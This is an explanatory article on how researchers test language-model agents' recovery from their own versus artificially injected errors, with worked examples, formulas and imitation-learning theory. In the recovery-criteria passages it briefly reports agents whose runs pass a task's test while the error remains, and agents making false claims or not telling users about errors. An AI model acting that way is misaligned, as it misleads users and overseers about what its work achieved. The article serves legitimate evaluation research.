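# On-policy versus artificially injected errors in studies of agent recovery

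## How recovery from errors is tested in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button, calling a function or running a command, and receives the results as new input. These agents browse websites, edit documents, write code and handle customer requests. Their mistakes often have lasting effects because an action can change a file or a bank balance. Research on agent recovery measures whether the agent finds its mistake, undoes it and still does what the user wanted.

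Researchers test how language-model agents recover from two kinds of errors. On-policy errors are mistakes an agent made on its own during a run. Researchers create injected errors by writing a wrong step into the record of a run or by causing a tool to fail. The two kinds may not lead to the same conclusions about how well an agent recovers.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Seattle to Boston. The agent receives an image of the airline's page, reasons about what to do, acts (it clicks on a field, say) and receives an image of the page as it now stands. It repeats this until it declares the task done or runs out of steps. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop down as follows. Let $g$ be the goal, $o_0$ the first observation, and $r_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ the reasoning, the action and the resulting observation at step $i$.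 After step $t$ the record of the run is

$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \dots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)),$$

and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and on that record:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t}).$$

The rule $\pi$ is the *policy*. The model's weights, the prompt, the available tools and the sampling settings all affect how probable each action is, so the same model with a different prompt is a different policy.

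A *trajectory* is the complete record of a run. The *history* is the part of the trajectory that the model has in its context when it chooses an action, and on long tasks it can be much shorter than the full trajectory. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on desktop computers. These agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the screen on which an agent made an error could drop out of its history while the damage remained.

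The damage from an error stays in the *environment state*, which is everything persistent about the machine or website, such as files, databases, open windows and half-filled forms. An observation shows only part of this state. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a phone screenshot leaves out the apps' databases and the file system. A wrong value can therefore remain in the state for many steps with no sign of it on the screen.

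### What counts as an error, and as a recovery

Suppose the agent in the flight task types "Seattle" into the destination field. This example is inspired by a real trace that Duan and colleagues describe, in which an agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. The agent recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

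Duan and colleagues take their definition from dependability engineering, where an *error* is an incorrect system state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from what the system was supposed to deliver. The misplaced "Seattle" is an error that could lead to a failure, such as a ticket for the wrong route.

To run an experiment, researchers have to decide at which step the error occurred, and their definitions differ. Lim and colleagues choose the first action that fails to advance the task. Hu and colleagues look for a "root cause", the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which the task would have remained solvable. If an agent opens the wrong menu, closes it and later picks the wrong date, the first error is opening the menu by Lim and colleagues' definition and picking the date by Hu and colleagues'. The root-cause definition also excludes every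 slip that the original agent corrected, so it selects only errors that one policy has already had a chance to fix and did not.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) automatically compares agents' runs with a reference solution. It treats a mismatch only as a candidate error, because the agent may have found another valid route.

*Recovery* means that the agent resolves the error through its own later reasoning and actions. Judging this requires a *recovery criterion*, an observable condition that shows the error is gone. For the flight task, the criterion might be that the departure field contains "Seattle" and the destination field contains "Boston" before the agent submits the search. If $R$ errors meet their criterion and $N$ do not, the *recovery rate* is $R/(R+N)$. Some researchers count the runs that contain errors rather than counting each error.

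### Noticing, repairing, finishing

"The agent recovered" can mean that the agent noticed the error, repaired it, or completed the task. Agents often do some of these without the others.

Recognising an error does not ensure that an agent repairs it. Hu and colleagues let six agents resume their own failed runs without warning them of an error, and had a judge check whether each agent recognised the problem. The task completion rate, averaged over the agents, was 15.6% for runs with recognition and 12.2% for runs without it. Many agents named a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged. The small difference in completion rates is a correlation and does not show that recognition helps, because errors that are easy to see may also be easy to fix.

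An agent can also repair an error without acknowledging it. Duan and colleagues annotated the step at which an error began, the step at which the agent visibly recognised it and the step at which it was gone. Of 725 recoveries, 172 had no recognisable moment of recognition. They give the case of an agent that already has enough information to choose between two products but keeps switching between their pages, learning nothing new. Eventually it picks the right one. The unproductive loop is over, and nowhere did the agent remark on it. In the flight task, an agent might reload the form for some unrelated reason and fill it in correctly the second time. (It's possible that some of these agents did register the error and just didn't write anything about it. Annotators can only work from the recorded text and behaviour.)

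Task completion is also a poor measure of repair. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, Dokme and colleagues started agents from states that contained an error and found 84 continuations that passed the task's own test. The original error remained in 40 of these, and some of those 40 still had a duplicate payment. An agent can also correct an error and still fail the task. On a set of telecom and banking tasks, the model Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors after receiving repair guidance, but in all ten cases it still failed to do what the user had asked.

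Recovery is still relevant to completing the task. In the traces that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every annotated error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Task difficulty could account for part of the difference, since easier tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely.

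### The recovery experiment

In most recovery experiments, researchers obtain an error, have the agent continue from the point after it, and apply a criterion to judge whether the agent recovered.

Researchers who test recovery either take errors from real runs or insert their own. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026), a tool-use benchmark, includes both real runs that went wrong and correct trajectories with inserted errors of 14 predefined types. Dokme and colleagues used only errors from real runs. They had ten models attempt 487 tasks, searched the runs for wrong changes to the state, and kept 129 of them as starting points.

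To start an agent from a point after an error, the experimenter has to restore both the environment state and the history, and the two have to agree. If the history records a misplaced "Seattle" but the form on the page is correct, there is nothing to repair. If the form is wrong but the history doesn't record the mistake, the agent meets an error that it apparently never made. Lim and colleagues restore the state by replaying the recorded actions from the start of the task. Where replay was unreliable, as in 15 of the 80 cases that human experts checked, they loaded a saved snapshot of the phone instead. Replay only works if the same actions lead to the same state, which is why Hu and colleagues switched off automatic updates and notifications. Because agents also record their actions in different formats, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, translate every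 recorded step into a common format and then into the format of the agent that takes over.

An experimenter can easily write or rewrite an agent's conversation history. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the API that programs use to call Claude models, describes a conversation as a list of user and assistant turns. The model's tool calls appear in assistant turns, and their results appear in user turns. The calling program supplies the whole list, so it can include an assistant turn that the model never wrote. It can also leave the last assistant turn unfinished, which is called *prefill*, and the model continues from that text as if it had written it. An experimenter could end the turn just after a wrong step and see whether the model corrects it. Anthropic rejects prefill on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so with those models the error has to go in a completed earlier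 turn.

The agent then continues on its own, usually without a warning that anything is wrong. Hu and colleagues allow up to 100 further steps. They run each case three times and count it as solved if any run completes the task, because the agent's actions are sampled and runs from the same point can differ. Some experimenters also vary the help they give. Dokme and colleagues compare no help with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, and guidance on how to undo it. This comparison helps distinguish an agent that cannot find an error from one that cannot fix it.

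The measured recovery rate can depend heavily on how recovery is defined. With repair guidance on the telecom and banking tasks, agents corrected the error in 54 of 455 runs (about 12%). Only 17 runs (about 4%) met Dokme and colleagues' definition of "complete recovery", which also requires the agent to finish the task, meet the user's goal, keep to the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error.

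Recovery rates also depend on which errors are counted, because some errors cannot be fixed. For example, if an agent has bought a ticket that the airline will neither change nor refund, nothing it does later can undo the purchase. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of their 129 errors were beyond repair, demonstrated a working fix for 57 and could not settle the other 57. A low recovery rate over all 129 is therefore partly due to errors that no agent could have fixed.

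In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends that experimenters who inject a fault first write down what the fault is, which state or outside effect must stay intact, how the run should continue and what measurements would count as acceptable. The same workload should also run without the fault. Otherwise, a failed run might only mean that the task was too hard for the agent.

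### Why not wait for errors to happen?

The most direct method is to run agents on ordinary tasks and watch what they do after their own mistakes. Duan and colleagues use this method, which gives recovery rates for unaltered runs. But it is expensive and makes agents hard to compare.

On-policy errors occur by chance, and in some tasks they are rare. Lim and colleagues note that it takes a full run to reach each failure state. Dokme and colleagues collected 4,568 runs, and their automatic search flagged a possible error in 1,185 of them, or about a quarter. The search only catches errors that change the environment state, so it would miss wrong information given to a user. A capable agent on an easy task might need hundreds of runs to produce a few usable errors.

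Researchers then have to find the mistake. In the failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, a median of 17 steps passed between the root cause and the first clear sign of it, and that sign often came only at the last step of the run. Bu and colleagues relied on human experts to locate root causes. Lim and colleagues automated part of the work with a language model that proposes error steps and checks them. It was correct on 90.8% of the steps it marked, though they had tuned it to favour missing errors over raising false alarms. A wrong label is harmful because every later continuation then starts from the wrong place.

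Even with perfect labels, recovery rates are hard to compare because different agents make different errors at different times. If agent A misplaces cities in forms and agent B misreads fare rules, A may recover more often just because a misplaced city is easier to spot. A better agent could even have a lower recovery rate if it has stopped making the easy mistakes and only the hard ones are left. Dokme and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison needs the same error and the same starting state for every agent. Most agents in such a comparison therefore start from a mistake and a history that another model produced.

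### One mistake, three versions

The flight booking can go wrong in at least three ways, and an experimenter could use any of them.

In an on-policy error, the agent makes the mistake itself. For example, it wrongly types "Seattle" into the destination field, and the form accepts the text without showing an error message. The reasoning that led to the mistake is still in the history, and if the agent misread the page layout once, it may well misread it again when it checks.

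In the second version, an experimenter takes a run without errors, rewrites the history so that the agent appears to have typed "Seattle" into the destination field, and changes the form to match. The page looks the same as in the first version, but the agent didn't make the mistake. It may not have the confusion that led to the original error, and it may rarely make such errors (there is no sharp threshold for how likely an error must be to count as the agent's own). This could make the mistake easier to catch, but the agent could also assume that its recorded action was correct and continue.

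In the third case, the agent fills in the form correctly and presses the search button, but the website returns a timeout. This is an external fault. *PALADIN* (2025) covers such faults with a training set built by inserting failures such as timeouts, malformed outputs and interface errors into recorded runs. The agent has no wrong decision to discover, and the failure is plain from the observation. Dokme and colleagues contrast such faults with one of the natural errors in their data, in which an agent enables roaming on the wrong phone line and receives a success message.

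Recovering from a timeout also takes different skills. The agent has to retry or find another route, and it may first have to check whether the request went through. Jarmak gives the example of a service that creates a support ticket just before the agent's process crashes. If the agent retries without checking, it creates a second ticket. Similarly, retrying after a booking page times out could charge the card twice if the first charge went through.

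Suppose an agent recovers from 80% of the errors in a benchmark built on timeouts. It may not correct 80% of the mistakes about a city's location that an experimenter writes into its history, or 80% of those it makes itself. If the recovery rate were the same in all three cases, researchers could inject whichever error is easiest to produce. If the rates differ, a recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing where the errors came from.

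## What makes an error on-policy

Whether an error is on-policy depends on the particular policy and history. One agent may often type "Seattle" into the destination field by mistake while another almost never does, and a single agent may make this mistake on one airline's page but not on another's.

Let $h$ be the history just before the error, including the user's goal, and let $e$ be the wrong action. The error is on-policy for the policy $\pi$ if

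$$\pi(e \mid h) \geq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold that the experimenter chooses. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is on-policy if the agent would make it in at least 1% of attempts from that point. An experimenter who uses this test should report the threshold.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edit a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text given the reasoning before it, and off-policy otherwise. Like the earlier definition, theirs depends on what comes before the insertion, but it covers any inserted text, correct or not, and doesn't quantify "plausibly".

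Macar and colleagues sort sentences by origin. The off-policy group contains handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences that the same model wrote in a different run. For the on-policy group, they sample sentences from the model at the point of insertion and keep those with the intended meaning.

An error's origin is a reasonable proxy for its probability under the tested model, but it can mislead. In one of their examples, the inserted sentence "But I'm not sure." comes from another model. In a second example, the same sentence comes from a different run of the tested model. Both insertions follow the same remark about who holds a passcode. If the rest of the preceding text was also the same, they had the same probability under the tested model. A model that reasons at length could easily write "But I'm not sure." there, which would make both insertions on-policy under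 the probability definition.

### One error under two policies

A language model generates an action one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole action is the product of the token probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log \pi(e \mid h) = \sum_k \log \pi(e_k \mid h, e_{<k}).$$

Here $e_k$ is the $k$-th token and $e_{<k}$ stands for the tokens of the action before it. Suppose the wrong action in the flight task has three tokens, and two policies give them these (invented) probabilities, with natural logarithms in brackets:

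| Token | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| type | 0.90 (−0.11) | 0.98 (−0.02) |
| destination | 0.10 (−2.30) | 0.02 (−3.91) |
| Seattle | 0.50 (−0.69) | 0.001 (−6.91) |
| Whole action | 0.045 (−3.10) | 0.00002 (−10.84) |

Policy A makes this error about once in 22 attempts and policy B about once in 51,000. With a threshold of 1%, the error is on-policy for A and off-policy for B. B starts with the destination field in 2% of attempts, but then types "Boston". An experimenter who scored only the choice of field would have called the error on-policy for B.

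This calculation works for short actions but not for long ones. A 30-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 has a probability of about 0.00002, the same as B's mistake, even though the model may often write something with that meaning. What matters is the total probability of all the strings that amount to the same mistake. There are too many to list, so the practical method is to sample many next actions from $h$ and count how often the mistake occurs.

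Researchers then have to decide which actions count as the same mistake. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) trains a model by contrasting an expert's actions with the model's own likely mistakes. It samples four actions at each step of the expert's run and reduces each one to the tool and its arguments, so that a difference in format doesn't count as a different action. Among the wrong actions, it keeps the one with the highest log-probability, summed over the action's tokens but not the history's.

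The agent's written reasoning complicates the test further. Suppose an agent writes that the first box on the page is for the departure city, when the box is for the destination. The agent will then almost certainly type "Seattle" into it. An experimenter who treats the written sentence as part of $h$ will get a high probability for the action, however rarely the agent misreads the page. The misreading is part of the mistake, so it belongs in $e$.

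### Producer, probability, role and execution

Descriptions of an error often conflate four properties: who produced it, how probable it is under the tested policy, which conversation role it appears in, and whether its consequences really happened.

An error can come from a person, a program, another model, the tested model or the environment. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B worked through tool-use tasks normally and a judge model marked the errors afterwards, so the tested model produced all of them. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), an injector creates the errors by following instructions to make a small, fluent edit to a concrete detail, such as a date or a quantity. The fluency makes the edit hard to spot, but the tested policy might never make that mistake on its own.

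The role is the speaker the conversation attributes the text to, which can be the model itself, the user or a tool. This may not be who produced the text. An experimenter can place another model's mistake in the tested model's turn, or quote the tested model's mistake in a user message. Role matters because models may correct the same error at different rates depending on which role it appears under.

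Execution concerns whether the wrong action actually runs in an environment. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced an argument in the agent's own tool call with a wrong one and then ran the tool, so the injected error had real consequences. This method only works on an agent that calls tools, and Gemini-2.0-Flash executed none in 165 of its 175 injected runs, which left few calls to corrupt. Chen and Yuille instead add an earlier wrong action and its correction to some training histories as text, and no environment runs during training.

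| Source of the error | Producer | Probability for the tested policy | Role | Consequences executed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | A program | Usually very low, unless the program imitates the model's errors | Whichever turn the program alters | Only if a corrupted action really runs |
| Handwritten error | A person | Unknown without a check, often low | The experimenter's choice | Only if the experimenter changes the environment to match |
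| Error written by another model | A model with instructions to make a mistake | Unknown without a check, even if the text is fluent | The experimenter's choice | Only if the experimenter changes the environment to match |
| Natural error of another model | Another model in an ordinary run | High for shared weaknesses, otherwise possibly very low | Usually the tested model's own turn | Yes in the original run, and again under a faithful replay |
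| Same model's error from another context | The tested model, from a different history | Possibly low, because the history has changed | Usually the model's own turn | Not in the new context, unless the experimenter runs the action there |
| Resampled error | The tested model, from this history | Usually above the threshold, unless the experimenter picked it from very many samples | The model's own turn | Only if the experimenter runs the sampled action |
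| Spontaneous error | The tested model, in this run | On-policy by definition | The model's own turn | Yes |
| External tool fault | A tool or the environment | Not defined, since the policy doesn't choose it | A tool result or other observation | Depends on whether the fault is real or simulated |

An error found by resampling can still be improbable. If an experimenter draws 1,000 continuations and only one contains the desired mistake, that mistake has a probability of roughly 0.1%. It would fail a test that requires a probability of at least 1%, even though the model wrote it.

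A spontaneous error can be just as rare, but it still counts as on-policy because the policy made it, and over many runs such errors occur in proportion to their probabilities. A set of injected errors may not match those proportions, even if each error passes the test. For example, half of them could be of a type that makes up only a twentieth of the agent's own mistakes.

Some test cases contain errors from several rows of the table. The harder of *ParaRecover*'s two levels, for example, includes cases with random errors injected into the later steps of trajectories that already contain a mistake. The original mistake and the injected error can have different producers and very different probabilities.

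### External faults

The probability test doesn't apply to external faults such as timeouts, because a policy assigns probabilities to actions and a timeout is an observation. An experimenter can ask how often real websites time out, but that rate is a property of the websites rather than the policy.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) separates internal errors, such as an agent passing the wrong arguments to a function, from external errors, which have causes outside the agent's control. Its benchmark consists of 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for querying the databases. Each question has at least two solutions that share no functions, so when the agent calls a function that would lead to the answer, the benchmark can disable that function and the agent has to find another solution. Every model tested did worse with these failures than without them.

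In this design, the agent chose every action in its history, and the experimenters altered only the environment's response. Injecting an external fault can therefore leave all of the agent's turns on-policy, which is hard to achieve when injecting a mistake.

An error message alone isn't enough to tell the two classes apart, because a call with wrong arguments, which is the agent's fault, can also return one. Wang and colleagues also discuss silent tool errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result without warning. These errors are external, but they can be as hard for the agent to detect as its own mistakes.

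### Natural errors can be off-policy

A natural error is on-policy for the agent that made it. It may not be for the agent that has to recover from it.

Bu and colleagues call the errors in their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, "policy-induced", in contrast to the synthetic errors and environment disturbances of earlier benchmarks. The errors come from failed runs of 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and the benchmark replays them so that the consequences are real. Models such as GPT 5.1 are then tested from the resulting situations. GPT 5.1 might make some of these errors too, but the way the benchmark is built doesn't ensure this, so "policy-induced" describes where the errors came from, not how probable they are for the model under test.

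The histories are also no longer entirely natural, because human experts repair any unrelated mistakes before the root cause so that each case starts without errors. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that converting between agents' formats is a limitation. They argue that it doesn't invalidate comparisons of one agent with itself at different distances from the error, since the conversion is the same each time. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to comparisons between agents.

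The same issue arises whenever a study tests several policies on the same errors. In *PivotOPD* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-8B and three trained policies each replay the same 72 mistakes eight times. Training may have made some of those mistakes rare for one policy and left them common for another.

An earlier checkpoint of a model (a saved version from before or during training) is therefore a different policy too. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained Qwen3-14B in four ways. On each of three benchmarks, they started all four trained policies from the same 100 faulty histories produced by the initial model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the initial model completed 9.1% of tasks and the best trained policy completed 79.4%. After a change that large, the trained policy would probably no longer make many of the initial model's errors. Chen and Yuille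 allow for such changes by sampling mistakes from the current model in every round of training.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide a closer case in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct solutions to arithmetic and Sudoku problems, and a second copy on a mixture that also contained injected errors with corrections. They then asked the second copy to correct errors made by the first, which they call "on-policy". The two copies probably make many of the same mistakes, but under the definition used here these are natural errors from a closely related model. Only a probability check would show how many are on-policy for the second copy.

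An error that passes the check may still follow a history that the tested policy would never have reached. Gao and colleagues make this precise by separating the source of the history from the source of the current action's opening tokens. Each can come from the model in training (the student) or from its teacher, which gives four combinations. For example, when Chen and Yuille sample a student's wrong action at a point in an expert's run, the action is on-policy but the history isn't.

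The opening tokens of an action can strongly affect how good the whole action is. Gao and colleagues gave a teacher model student histories with unresolved errors. For Qwen3-8B, judges rated 80.2% of the teacher's next actions appropriate when the teacher wrote the whole action, but only 56.2% when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's operation. Prefilling half of a wrong action is therefore a different test from placing a finished wrong action in the history, because the model may have no good way to complete an action it appears to have started.

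### Injected errors can be on-policy

If an experimenter injects exactly the step the model was likely to write, the injected error has the same probability as the model's own. Wu and colleagues came close to this on multiplication problems. They studied the mistakes that fine-tuned models made and wrote a program that imitates them, for instance by adding an unneeded carry or replacing one digit.

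The test of the program used 100 reasoning traces in which a model had made a calculation error. Each trace was cut just before the first wrong step, and the program generated 10,000 wrong steps from there. For 95.3% to 99.0% of the traces, depending on the model, at least one matched the model's own wrong step token for token.

This shows that the program can produce nearly all of the model's errors, but not that the model would make most of the program's errors. Suppose that at some step the program writes the model's usual mistake 15% of the time and otherwise writes mistakes that the model makes once in a million attempts. The program would cover the model's usual mistake, but 85% of the errors it injects there would be off-policy. Wu and colleagues found that the program gave the model's exact mistake a probability above 15% in 70% of the traces for Qwen2.5 and in 30% for gemma-3. To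 find out how many of the injected errors are on-policy, one would have to measure how likely the model is to make them.

Sampling settings can also move an error's probability across the threshold. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. Suppose policy B's only options for the field are "departure" at 0.98 and "destination" at 0.02. The wrong field then has a probability of 12.5% at $T = 2$ and 0.04% at $T = 0.5$. An error that appears only at high temperature is on-policy for the high-temperature policy but may well be off-policy for the one that users get.

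Some decoding settings make the error impossible. Macar and colleagues use top-p sampling at 0.95, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach 95% probability, so B would never choose the destination field. Wu and colleagues mainly use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Every action then has a probability of either 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold no longer matters.

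A prefill can also pass the test when the environment isn't changed to match, even though the agent then has nothing to repair. If an experimenter writes the misplaced "Seattle" into policy A's turn but leaves the form empty, the action is still on-policy because A would take it with 4.5% probability. But the next screenshot shows an empty destination field, which A would hardly ever see after typing into it.

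### Why closed models often rule out the check

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can feed in the history and the error and read the log-probability of every token. Providers of closed models often return no log-probabilities, or return them only for text the model has just generated, not for an error the experimenter supplies. They may also hide the model's reasoning, so the experimenter can't score the reasoning behind a mistake or restore it in a later run. If a provider also rejects prefill, as Anthropic does for its Fable models, the experimenter can't have the model continue from the middle of a turn.

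The remaining method is to send the same history many times and count the errors. This works for common mistakes. If policy A were a closed model, 1,000 calls would produce about 45 cases of the misplaced "Seattle". For policy B they would almost certainly produce none. If the error never appears in $n$ calls, its probability is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 1,000 calls without the error would show that B makes it less than 0.3% of the time. That would make the error off-policy at a 1% threshold, but it can't distinguish an error that B makes once in 51,000 attempts from one that it never makes. Each call must also include the whole history, which makes the method expensive for errors late in a long run.

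## Covariate shift and exposure bias

Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs encountered the problem of off-policy states well before language-model agents existed. A program trained to copy an expert's actions could match them almost perfectly on the expert's own runs and still fail when it acted alone, because its first mistake took it to a state the expert had never visited.

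This problem is called *covariate shift*. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) defines it as the mismatch between the states the expert visits, which the learner trains on, and the states the learner visits when it acts. In this literature, a *state* is everything that affects what happens next. For a language-model agent, this is the history and the environment state.

### How one mistake leads to many

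*Imitation learning* trains a policy, the learner, on an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each state from the expert's runs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's losses can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restated that result and proposed a training method that can avoid the quadratic growth.

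Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of the learner's policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

To see why, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the rate of disagreement at step $t$, again on the expert's states. These rates average to $\varepsilon$, so they sum to $T\varepsilon$. Now let the learner and the expert start from the same state. Until they first disagree they follow the same path, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be in states for which it has no examples. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Adding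 up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \leq T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is also the highest possible total cost, so it rules nothing out. The sum in the middle is tighter, at 50.5 if the error rate is the same at every step. If the first mistake causes an error at every later step, the exact expected cost is about 37, because the learner makes no mistakes in 37% of runs and often makes its first mistake late in the other runs. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected cost would be 1.

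Ross and colleagues cite an example of quadratic growth in sequence prediction, with a formula for the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The same formula describes a model that has to copy a single bit from one step to the next and miscopies it with probability $\varepsilon$. After one slip, every output is wrong until a second slip flips the bit back. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the formula gives about 29 mistakes. If a test supplied the correct previous bit at each step, the model would make only one mistake on average.

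These are bad cases, and how bad a real case is depends on what the learner does after its first mistake. Suppose it errs with probability 0.01 at each step until then, and with some other fixed probability from then on. Over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is:

| Error rate after the first mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 1.7 |
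| 0.10 | 4.3 |
| 0.50 | 18.9 |
| 1.00 | 37.2 |

All six learners have the same error rate on the expert's states, so we couldn't tell them apart by testing on those states. The left-hand column is close to what researchers studying recovery try to measure.

### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues get a better bound by measuring the error rate on the states that the learner visits. Let $\varepsilon$ now be that rate, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

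$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares runs in which the learner acts first and the expert finishes. A run in which the learner acts for $t$ steps differs from one in which the expert takes over one step sooner only in who acts at step $t$. The learner disagrees with the expert there with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the cost. Summing these differences from $t = 1$ to $t = T$ shows that the cost of a run by the learner alone exceeds that of a run by the expert alone by at most $u(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T)$, or $uT\varepsilon$.

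The bound therefore grows in proportion to $T$ as long as $u$ doesn't grow with $T$. Whether $u$ grows depends on whether the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If an expert needs two extra actions to move "Seattle" out of the destination field, and the learner could make no worse mistake, $u$ is 2 and the bound for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ is also 2. If the agent could buy a non-refundable ticket at the first step and spoil the rest of the task, $u$ is close to 100 and the bound is about as large as the quadratic one. Since $u$ is a maximum, one irreversible action is enough to raise it, however rarely the learner takes that action.

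The two bounds also use the same letter for different quantities. A learner that errs in 1% of the expert's states might err in 10% of its own, which would make the second bound 20 when $u = 2$. Training has to lower the error rate on the learner's own states, which requires examples from those states.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects these examples as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's runs.
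2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data, and train the next policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The learner's actions, including its mistakes, determine which states are visited, and the expert labels those states with the actions it would take. If the learner steers a car towards the edge of the road, the training data will include that position and the turn that leads back. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because an untrained policy makes mistakes that later policies won't make, and these lead to states that won't matter later. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in a 3D racing game, on Super Mario Bros. and on handwriting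 recognition. It often worked best when the expert took no actions after the first round and only supplied labels.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of DAgger rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss, over the states from all rounds, of the best policy that the learner's model could represent. If no such policy imitates the expert well on those states, the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, a condition that neural networks don't generally meet. In its simplest form, it assumes an unlimited number of runs per round as well. DAgger also needs an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, which is hard for a human annotator when that state is, for example, a half-broken spreadsheet.

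More recent theory narrows the gap between the two approaches. The quadratic bound keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed as $T$ grows, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples, so the error rate per step may fall. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, then $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10. Doubling the length raises this to 40 if the error rate stays the same, but only to 20 if the error rate halves. Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, can do better. If the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range and longer tasks don't require a more complex class of policies, the number of demonstrations needed for a given performance doesn't have to grow with $T$. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider are consistent with this result. When the total reward was rescaled to be independent of length, the shortfall against the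 expert did not grow on longer tasks.

These results weaken the claim that a learner must train on its own states to do well on long tasks. They are less informative about recovery, because a cloned policy can meet such a guarantee by rarely leaving the expert's path, without learning how to get back to it.

### Exposure bias in text generators

Text generators have the same problem, with tokens in place of actions. During standard training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, which is called *teacher forcing*. When it generates text, it continues from its own tokens instead. This version of covariate shift is called *exposure bias* because this training never exposes the model to its own mistakes.

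Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to close the gap gradually. Early in training, the model sees mostly correct previous tokens, and later it sees mostly tokens it has generated. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes the algorithm. At each position, the model samples a token conditioned on the context so far. With probability $p$, this token is added to the context for later positions; otherwise, the correct token is added. The target is always the token from the original text.

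That last detail separates scheduled sampling from DAgger. Suppose the original text is "fly from Seattle to Boston" and the model samples "to" in place of "from". The context is now "fly to", but the next target is still "Seattle", so the model is trained to write "fly to Seattle", which gives the wrong destination. An expert who saw "fly to" would continue with "Boston". Scheduled sampling puts the model's own errors in its context but has no expert to supply the correct next word.

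The method is now mainly of historical interest. It improved several sequence prediction tasks, and Bengio and colleagues used it in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning challenge. But the model has to generate its context one token at a time during training, which is slow. Developers of current language models more often let a pretrained model produce whole answers or runs, then train it on those with rewards or a teacher's corrections.

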